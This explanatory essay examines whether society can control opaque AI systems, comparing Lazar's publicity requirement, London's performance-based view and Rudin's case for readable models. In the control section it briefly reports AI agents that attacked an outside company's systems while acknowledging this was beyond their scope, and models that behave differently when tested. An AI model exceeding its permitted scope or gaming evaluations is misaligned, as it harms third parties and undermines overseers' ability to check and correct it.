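# Can society control AI systems that most people cannot understand, and what would transparency require?

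## Why AI systems are hard to understand, and what control means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with human judgement, such as recognising a face, estimating whether a borrower will repay or answering a question in ordinary language. Most current AI is built with machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from many examples. Governments use these systems to allocate healthcare and welfare and to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Companies use them to grant credit, price insurance and choose what people see online.

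Few of the people affected by AI systems know how they work, and this matters politically because the systems are used to exercise power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that informs pre-trial detention in the United States. Previously, an individual could sway bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS can now do it by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness rather than another, and the company keeps the program secret.

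Even the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, do not fully understand them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in September, in *AI creators race to understand their creations*, that every company at the frontier now has a team working to understand what its own AI is doing.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot understand how it works. In 2016, Jenna Burrell proposed separating the reasons for opacity, and Selbst and Barocas adapted her scheme for lawyers in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the others.

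The simplest reason AI systems are hard to understand is secrecy, because whoever holds the code and the data does not share them. Sometimes the people concerned do not even know that a system exists. Selbst and Barocas give as an example the many consumer scores that companies produce for other businesses. Firms keep their methods secret because trade-secret law protects a method only while its owner restricts access to it, and because applicants might make their finances appear to meet a lender's criteria if the lender published them. The remedy is disclosure, which a statute or a court order can compel. The demand for disclosure predates the use of machine learning in lending or policing. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government wrote that no record-keeping system for personal data should have a secret existence.

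A system can remain too complex to understand even after its workings are disclosed. Published source code doesn't help someone who cannot program, and large systems are too complex for any one programmer to grasp. The remedy is to bring in experts, whom a regulator can hire and a court can appoint. Selbst and Barocas argue that neither secrecy nor complexity is unique to algorithms; a human loan officer can also keep criteria private. In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten drew similar distinctions and suggested that explainability may come down to commonsense principles for any system, algorithmic or otherwise.

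Machine learning does raise a new problem, inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas use the word for rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Even an expert with complete access cannot follow them. In the magazine Nautilus in 2016, Aaron Bornstein described a model based on an insurance company's customer records. Its builders could not explain it to people without training in machine learning, and such training might not have helped, because the model was a neural network whose inner steps often match nothing a human would recognise. The remedy is research, which takes time and may fail, so no court can order its results the way it orders the release of a file.

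### How a trained model differs from a written program

Unlike a conventional program, a trained model has no line of code that accounts for a particular decision. A person wrote every instruction in a conventional program, so if it refuses a loan after two missed payments, an investigator can find the line that caused the refusal and ask its author for the reason.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes deep learning, the usual method for building AI systems. A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each layer passes signals to the next. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After many adjustments, the network detects patterns that nobody programmed into it.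 In an image model, early layers may respond to edges, while deeper layers combine edges into faces.

The designers therefore choose the layout of the network, the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting weights, but they do not specify what the system learns. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen that "you're sort of growing it".

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on four factors. Every applicant starts with 30 points, gains 2 for each year in their current job and 1 for each $2,000 of annual income, and loses 10 for each payment missed in the past year and 1 for each percent of income that goes to existing debts. The lender approves anyone with 45 points or more. An applicant with five years in the job, an income of $40,000, one missed payment and 12% of income going to debts scores 30 + 10 + 20 − 10 − 12 = 38, so the lender refuses the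 loan. The applicant can check that sum by hand, see that without the missed payment the score would have been 48 and the loan approved, and argue that 10 points is too harsh a penalty.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model that has a trillion weights. (The figure is illustrative for a lender, though in 2022 Lazar was already writing about general-purpose models that represent trillions of relations among variables.) Each weight is a number, such as 0.0173, that gives the strength of one connection and means nothing by itself. Reading one weight a second without stopping would take a person about 31,700 years. A computer can run through the whole list in seconds, but the list still doesn't contain an explanation in any form that a person could pick out.

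Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that separate the scorecard from large trained models, which often lack all four. The scorecard is linear, since each missed payment lowers the score by the same 10 points. It is monotonic, since more income never lowers the score. It is continuous, since a small change in debt never makes the score jump. And it is low-dimensional, since it has only four variables. Their minimum test for understanding a model is whether a person can simulate it mentally, predicting the output from a given input. Anyone can do that with the scorecard.

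Being able to look inside a system does not mean understanding it. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, compares the problem to one in biology, where scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Henry is still somewhat hopeful, because anyone who holds a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer, and because a young science can be unfinished without being impossible. That is a fair argument, but AI systems already affect people who apply for loans or appear in court.

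Interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally, is making progress. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess-playing system AlphaZero by solving puzzles. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. They were already experts in the system's task, unlike a borrower refused a loan by an AI system.

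Even with perfect research, a rule could be short, public and easy to apply, and still nobody could say why it holds. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to decide which style of shoe to advertise to them. If the invented lender added 5 points for buying pears, the score would still be easy to add up, but the applicant would have no idea how to argue with it.

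Several sources of opacity can affect the same AI system. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report covering "Model 2", an unreleased model that the public could not examine and that the company had no plans to offer externally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

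### What control consists of

Societies use technologies before they fully understand them, and most people live comfortably with machines they could not explain. They rely on control, which is a society's ability to set limits on a technology, notice when those limits are broken, correct or stop the technology, and hold someone responsible. Lazar describes legitimate power in similar terms, with limits before anyone acts, rules while they act, and accountability afterwards.

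Society controls cars even though most drivers don't understand the software in their brakes. Legislatures set speed limits and safety standards, and require drivers to have a licence. Speed cameras, periodic inspections and crash investigations reveal breaches. A driver can brake, the police can take a car off the road, and a manufacturer can recall every car of a faulty type. Insurance, product liability and criminal law determine who is responsible for damage. This control requires measurable limits, people whose job is to check them, a physical means of stopping the car, and someone who is legally responsible. It developed slowly, and Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that serious efforts to steer technologies such as cars, nuclear power and plastics have usually come only after some damage.

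The comparison has a weak point, because somebody does understand a car. An engineer can take the brakes apart and say why they failed. With a trained model, there may be nobody who can explain a failure, and this makes every part of control harder. A speed limit is a number, but a breach of a limit such as "treat applicants fairly" may be invisible in any single case. Noticing breaches depends on tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Once a developer has published a system's weights for anyone to download, nobody can guarantee that the system can be stopped, because nobody can recall the copies. Responsibility is also hard to establish. Müller lists what a person with a legal claim over digital data must do: identify the responsible entity, prove the act, perhaps prove intent, and find a court that considers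 itself competent.

An incident from July 2026 shows how some parts of control can work while others fail. OpenAI had given a coding benchmark to a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. VandeHei and Allen recount that the agents instead targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and carried on. So a limit existed, and the breach left a record. But investigators read the record only afterwards, and it was so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose on its own to slow its most advanced training to put stronger security in place. Under light federal regulation, VandeHei and Allen write, AI companies also decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. There was some control in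 this case, but most of it belonged to the company rather than to society.

### Who has to understand what

In Lazar's account, an explanation gives a particular audience a justified understanding, not just the feeling of having understood. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow. Transparency also depends on the audience, because information about a system is useful when it reaches people who can act on it. A demand for transparency is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who those people are.

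Suppose the invented lender now uses the trained model. The refused applicant is one of the people affected by its decision. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), such a person is likely to ask whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. The paper contrasts these questions with those of people who build systems, who want to know whether the system works as intended and complies with equality law.

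Specialist examiners, such as auditors, a regulator's technical staff or outside researchers, have to answer the same questions as the builders without taking the builders' word for it. They need documents, data and sometimes the model itself. A court has the narrower task of deciding one dispute on evidence that both sides can contest. A legislature needs to know enough to write a rule and later judge whether it works. Citizens are the largest audience and the easiest to forget, because most of them have no complaint against this lender and never will. They still have a stake in whether lenders use their power within the rules, and they need to be able to tell without a computer science degree.

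Information that is useful to one of these audiences can be useless to another. An examiner could use the full set of weights, but almost nobody else could. A letter saying that one missed payment tipped the decision might satisfy the applicant, but a court couldn't tell from it whether the model disadvantages applicants of one race.

### Three fields and three answers

The problem differs by use. In national security, intelligence agencies use AI to help decide whom to watch, and official secrecy adds to whatever is inscrutable in the model. In economic prediction, which includes credit scores, banks' risk models and official forecasts, an estimate that few people can check may determine who gets a loan or how a government plans its budget. In entertainment, recommendation systems select and rank the videos, songs or posts that each user sees. They do this billions of times a day, and users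 would rarely think to appeal any single decision.

There are roughly three views on how society can control AI systems that most people cannot understand. The first is that power must be explainable to those who live under it. Lazar argues that competent citizens must be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately. The second is that proven performance can replace understanding. In an interview with VentureBeat, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its inner workings. On this view, people accept most technologies because they work reliably under real conditions. The third is that institutions such as regulators and auditors, which can see what citizens cannot, can exercise control on the public's behalf. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale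 has proposed reforms along these lines.

All three require limits and someone to enforce them, but they differ on what people are owed, including whether an applicant refused by an accurate and fair system is still entitled to the reasons. It is also uncertain how much tests can show about a system's accuracy and fairness, because a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. If society delegates the job to experts, it is unclear how citizens who cannot follow the experts' work could tell whether they were doing it well. And if the experts do not understand the system either, it is unclear what control they would have on the public's behalf.

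## The view that power must be explainable to citizens

On the first of the three views, the invented lender must be able to explain how it decides because it has power over applicants, even if its model is accurate and treats every group of them fairly. Lazar (2022) gives the fullest argument for this view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*.

### From power to explanation

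The argument has five steps.

1. AI systems give some people power over others. Power here means the ability to shape someone's prospects, options or beliefs when that person cannot do the same in return. Governments and companies also use these systems to govern, which means setting and enforcing the rules of an institution, as a platform does when it removes posts.
2. Such power needs a justification even when it does good, because it conflicts with individual freedom, with people's standing as equals and with a community's ability to run its own affairs.
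3. Good results supply only part of the justification. Where the stakes are high, those who govern must also act in the right way, within limits and under rules (procedural legitimacy). And they must have the right to govern, which for Lazar comes from democratic authorisation (proper authority).
4. Power meets these two standards only if competent citizens can determine that it does. This is the publicity requirement.
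5. Citizens can determine this only if the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.

Lazar does not object to algorithmic power in itself. In *Lecture I* (2024), a later lecture on governing the "algorithmic city", he says that a community can authorise it through democratic procedures.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Lazar imagines a state that pursues good ends, but whose citizens cannot possibly find out whether it keeps to its limits or has any right to rule. Nobody could hold such a state to account, because nobody would know when it had broken a rule. Lazar thinks this state lacks legitimacy and authority almost by definition.

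Lazar then imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But this constable cannot prove the appointment, so you cannot tell whether the order comes from a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed.

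The example of the constables supports a weaker conclusion than that of the secret state. A public register of names would solve the town's problem without anyone knowing how the computer chose them. The example therefore supports a duty to show who authorised whom, but not a duty to explain how officials reach their decisions. To support the second duty, Lazar compares authorisation with consent. People who agree to something without knowing what it is have hardly consented, and citizens have likewise hardly authorised someone to act in ways they can't find out about. He also argues from equality that the powerful do not treat you as an equal if you cannot tell whether they do.

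### Who receives the explanation, and what it covers

In Lazar's view, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. For example, an official without the proper authority might refuse a visa to someone who did not qualify anyway. The applicant may have little to complain about, but the public does, because it never gave the official that power.

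Lazar keeps the requirement achievable in two ways. He requires explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could understand, so nobody has to tailor them to each person's abilities, and citizens have to make some effort. He also allows an explanation of the decision system to replace explanations of each decision. This makes most sense where the individual stakes are low but add up, as when a platform ranks posts. The explanation has to be available on demand, and sometimes it can go to elected representatives instead of directly to the public.

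It has to cover six things:

- the rules that the system applies, because engineers can bury a rule in software or replace it with one that is easier to compute;
- the evidence, including the training data, so that people can object if, for example, browsing history affects their credit;
- whether the system treats like cases alike, which a counterfactual explanation can help to show by changing an applicant's race and keeping the relevant facts the same;
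- robustness, meaning whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision, or whether an engineer chose arbitrarily among equally accurate models that treat individuals differently;
- the people responsible, and what each of them contributed to the outcome;
- the chain of authorisation, from the decision back to the citizens.

The last item often causes trouble for private companies. Governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to platforms, which remove too much material because they want to avoid liability. Lazar argues that the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. He doubts that users' agreement to the terms of service can provide that authorisation, since staying off the internet is not a reasonable alternative for most people.

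Explaining power to citizens does not require anyone to read a model's weights, and Lazar states that technical explanations of inscrutable models are not essential. He gives a similar answer to critics who point out that human minds are opaque too. A judge can explain the procedure, evidence and rationale behind a ruling without describing what went on in the judge's brain.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much explaining a simple rule can achieve. From 2015 to 2020, the government used an automated system to identify people it calculated had been overpaid welfare benefits and to send them debt notices. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

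People's entitlements depended on their income in each fortnight. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes how the system instead spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. That works for someone on a steady wage, but not for seasonal or casual workers.

In an invented example, a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when they earn nothing. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Because the person has no income while claiming, $600 a fortnight is the correct payment and they owe nothing. The averaging rule instead divides their annual income of $26,000 by 26 and treats them as earning $1,000 every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by $400, to $200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights and demands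 $5,200.

The explanation that mattered was of this rule. It fits in a sentence, anyone who can divide can check it, and it covers every notice at once. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without learning why they in particular had received a notice. Lawyers could also compare the rule with the law. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the official inquiry found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that it worked out people's income in a way the Social Security Act did not allow. (Lazar calls the averaging rule unconstitutional, but the breach was of an ordinary statute.)

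Citizens needed to know the rule to challenge it, but they also needed a court with the power to act on the challenge. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" and concluded that people knew from the start that it conflicted with social security law. The prime minister's statement accuses ministers of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. Those ministers belonged to a rival party, but the dates support the claim of delay, since the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. It has cost the government more than 2.4 billion Australian dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

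### A right of the person affected

The duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the public, so an applicant could be given no reasons for a decision as long as citizens could check the system. Vredenburgh argues that the individual has a right to those reasons. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to evaluate teachers after it set out to improve its schools in 2009. The city used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

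Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to them and challenge mistakes. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, among which she includes private ones that distribute goods people can hardly do without.

Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough for people to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh observes that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the score. To contest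 it, they would need to know why the employers thought the score was relevant to the job.

She therefore wants institutions to disclose the rules behind their decisions, the main reasons for those rules, and what people can generally do to get a better result. A personalised account of every decision would cost too much. Instead, institutions should provide experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who could once tell welfare claimants in Indiana which signature was missing from a form. Some laws already require part of this. US lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit.

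Vredenburgh is stricter than Lazar in one respect. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with them. On this reasoning, a welfare agency could not cut payments using a model that nobody could explain, even if the model made few mistakes. She would still allow some complex models, because accurate predictions can help distribute benefits fairly.

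### Public authority and public acceptance

Public bodies may owe people an explanation of each decision as well as an account of the system as a whole. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes up a test from the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, which requires an authority to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and applicable rules in a way that the people affected can follow. A tax office can justify a fine for late filing by pointing to the deadline and the date of the return. If it fined people because they resembled others who file late, it could point to a statistical pattern but not to anything the person fined had done. A fine based only on a model's prediction would fail the test even if the prediction were correct.

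Abiri examines whether people believe that the power over them is rightful, while Lazar asks whether it is. A system can perform well and still lose public acceptance. Social media, for example, gave people many more ways to speak and organise, yet users came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules. People can also accept power that may not be rightful. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was online censorship.

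When nobody can explain a system's individual decisions, Abiri recommends that institutions publish stable principles about what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer an impartial review. Lazar could accept all of these measures. But a company could publish principles and set up a review board without changing how its system treats anyone. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing". Public acceptance is therefore weak evidence that citizens could check the system.

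### Whether ordinary people can recognise legitimate power

The publicity requirement assumes that competent citizens can recognise legitimate power when they have the right information. Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that sometimes they cannot. He defines legitimate power as power that is at least permissible to exercise. He calls legitimacy transparent if people of average mental capacity could realistically find out, in every case, whether an institution is legitimate.

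Brinkmann's direct argument starts from the premise, shared by most theorists, that extremely unjust power is illegitimate. But extreme injustice can go unnoticed. His example is Smith, a talented student of colour from a working-class background who attends an elite college. Tutors judge Smith more harshly than they judge his peers and help him less, other students belittle him, and he drops out. The dean sees only demanding teachers and harmless banter. Even Smith may conclude that he lacked the talent. Some members of past societies built on slavery or class hierarchy were likewise in no position to see the injustice. If extreme injustice can go unnoticed, then power can be illegitimate without people realising it.

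According to the indirect argument, people call power illegitimate in order to criticise existing arrangements, but those arrangements also influence what people can notice. For example, a society may have taught nearly everyone that its rulers are rightful. If power were illegitimate only when ordinary people could tell, nobody could correctly call those rulers' power illegitimate.

Lazar's best reply is that his view requires a weaker kind of transparency than the one Brinkmann attacks. Brinkmann's transparency requires people to be able to recognise both legitimate and illegitimate power. Under the publicity requirement, power is legitimate if citizens can determine that it is, and not otherwise. Smith's college can therefore be acting illegitimately without anyone knowing it, and a later critic can be right to say so.

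Brinkmann also offers a counterexample to this narrower claim, in which a radical feminist government has a right to obedience from sexists who are in no position to know this. Lazar's framework helps answer the objection because it separates the justice of a government's aims from its procedures and its authority, and the publicity requirement covers only the last two. The sexists may be unable to see that the aims are just, but they can still find out whether the government won the election and kept within its powers.

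This reply doesn't remove the whole difficulty. Treating like cases alike is one of Lazar's procedural standards, and Smith's tutors broke it without anyone noticing. Suppose another college treats its students fairly but looks the same from outside. Citizens cannot determine that this college is legitimate either, so under the publicity requirement it isn't. Lazar can make this conclusion less severe because he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, and a college that compares marks across groups of students gives the public more evidence than one that keeps no such records. The same applies to a lender, since each applicant sees one decision, and it may take statistical work to find a pattern that no explanation of the official rules would reveal.

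### What an inscrutable model can still satisfy

A lender whose model has a trillion weights can meet some of Lazar's demands in full. Contracts, minutes and job descriptions show who is responsible and how authority was delegated, so the lender can document both however hard the model is to understand. It can record who chose the training data, who set the cut-off score, who approved the system and which law permits its use.

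The lender can also disclose its evidence by listing the training data and the facts it collects about each applicant. That would show whether browsing history went into the model, but not how the model uses the information it receives. Lazar notes that these systems are good at inferring race from other information.

Tests can partly show whether a model treats like cases alike and whether its decisions are robust to small changes. The lender can change one fact in an application and run it again, or compare refusal rates between groups. Changing an applicant's recorded race may reveal little, though, because race affects many other parts of a person's life. Testers can also try thousands of small changes and still miss the one that reverses a decision, because a small change in input sometimes causes a large change in a large model's output.

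The rules are the hardest part to explain. With Robodebt, anyone could point to the division. The lender can publish the goal it set for the model and the cut-off score, but nobody can state the calculation in between as a rule that a citizen could assess. Lazar finds the same problem in chatbots. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, refused a request, the cause could have been a separate content filter, the original training or later adjustments. Lazar welcomes Anthropic's publication of a "constitution", a set of written principles for its model Claude, but says it is still unclear how Claude applies them.

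Lazar also wants evidence that a system decides for the right reasons and does not mistake a correlation for a cause. He compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who follows horoscopes and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The demand for such evidence is hard to reconcile with his claim that technical explanations are inessential. Anyone can see which factors count in the scorecard, but finding out which ones affect the larger model's decisions would take interpretability research, or a simpler model that imitates it and might mislead. A lender or a welfare agency may therefore have to accept a less accurate system if it wants one whose rule it can state.

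## The view that proven performance can stand in for understanding

In medicine, choosing a less accurate system can lead to deaths. The philosopher Alex John London therefore argues that where people know little about causes, they should trust a system that has passed careful tests, even if no one can explain how it works.

### Medicine without mechanisms

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers know a great deal about materials, loads and how they interact. The client can follow the explanation and hold the engineer to it. But doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain.

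Plausible explanations have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than those who did not take them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

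London concludes that in fields like this, measured accuracy is a better ground for trust than an explanation. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a treatable cancer. An opaque model finds 920 of them and a readable model finds 880, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model means missing 40 more cancers, and anyone who makes that choice has to explain what those patients get in return. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) later used the same phrase to criticise the preference for more accurate but opaque models.

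London wants regulators to approve a model for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, rather than let hospitals use any model that scores well. Researchers would first compare the model with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. Society could then limit how the model is used and notice when those limits are breached, even if nobody understood the model.

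### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The project's researchers still decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients.

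Their reason came from a less accurate system that expressed what it learned as rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

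The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low risk would have scored well.

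Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however accurate it looks. The 2015 paper describes a readable model that allows this. For each factor, such as age, a curve shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk. The model adds these amounts together, along with a few adjustments for pairs of factors. On data from 14,199 patients it scored 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, an opaque method. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert could remove that term without changing the others. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, patterns the original project had missed.

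London replies that whether the asthma prediction is wrong depends on what the model is for. If the aim is to find the patients most likely to die under standard care, asthma patients are at lower risk, and the model could help identify others who need more care than they now get. If the aim is to decide who can safely go home, the data are a poor guide for many patients, because everyone's outcome partly reflects the treatment they received. On this account, the mistake would be to use a model for a decision nobody had tested it on. London adds that readable models can also mislead, because people who see a plausible association may mistake it for a cause.

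London is right about the mistake, but the researchers discovered it by reading a rule. A trial of the actual decision could also have revealed it, but only through the deaths of asthma patients who were sent home. Doctors could have caught this error without looking inside the model, by comparing its predictions for patients with and without asthma. But that method works only for patterns someone thinks to check, and the researchers were worried about the patterns no one would think to check.

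### Whether people are easier to understand

Human decisions can be hard to explain too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold AI to a double standard. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression of the applicant and find reasons afterwards. Judges publish their reasons, but these can hide the real ones, and research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors. Appeals correct only some of this, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility.

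Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Judges don't have to meet that standard, and Young (2022) reports a possible reason from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand less of human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand them.

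Zerilli and colleagues still want AI systems to give reasons, but of the kind people give each other. An insurer could tell a driver, for example, that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. They also think oversight should be stricter when more is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides.

One reply is that society can question, punish and replace human decision-makers. A tribunal can ask an official a follow-up question, and an official who discriminates can lose their job. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. That may be true of a credit-scoring system, but it is harder to say of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

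Punishment also establishes who is responsible for the damage. A model cannot be held responsible, but the company behind it can, because a regulator can question its managers, fine the company and order it to withdraw the model. The reply therefore gives society a good reason to require that someone be responsible for every system, but a weaker reason to require that people understand how each one works.

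Hill makes a stronger objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that human minds are all opaque in much the same way. They evolved slowly, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden errors may be new. A lending model, for example, may discriminate in ways nobody has thought of, whereas investigators know what to look for in a prejudiced loan officer. This should worry anyone who relies on proven performance, because a new model has no track record. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

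### What accuracy leaves out

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could greatly benefit medicine, but they deny that the more accurate system is always better for patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and are more likely to do so when it seems opaque. In the invented screening programme, suppose that doctors follow up 95% of the readable model's correct alerts but only 85% of the opaque model's. The readable model then leads to treatment for 836 patients, and the more accurate opaque model for only 782. Hatherley and colleagues argue that in such a case the preference for accuracy is the lethal prejudice.

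This is still an argument from results, and London could accept it. A trial that measured what happened to patients would reflect the alerts that doctors ignored, and if the readable model came out ahead, London would have reason to choose it. The disagreement begins when people want reasons even though they would do better with the opaque model. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put explanations above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. This may be because patients and doctors usually want the same outcome. A welfare agency demanding money and the claimant who must pay it want different outcomes, and a system's good average record does not help the claimant contest the debt.

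### Whether readable models are less accurate

Much of this dispute would disappear if readable models were just as accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. The claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income.

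Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge could apply these rules without a computer, and with fewer entries there would be fewer chances for error. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms with 130 factors would contain at least one error. COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it.

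Readable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed false assumptions and errors in the data.

Research since 2025 suggests that readable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones on tabular data, but don't always match them. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, evaluated newer additive models, the family to which Caruana's pneumonia model belongs. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call that evaluation strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. In their own study, they compared 16 readable methods with each other on 216 datasets and found that none was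 consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't. A lender might therefore have to try several methods before concluding that only an opaque one will do. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and usually came close to the opaque ones.

The results in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, are less favourable to Rudin. It rates methods using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A readable additive model scored 1292 and an opaque neural network 1569. On the usual Elo formula, the readable model would win only about 17% of comparisons against the neural network. Elo reflects how often a model wins but gives little information about the margin, which might be too small to matter to a borrower.

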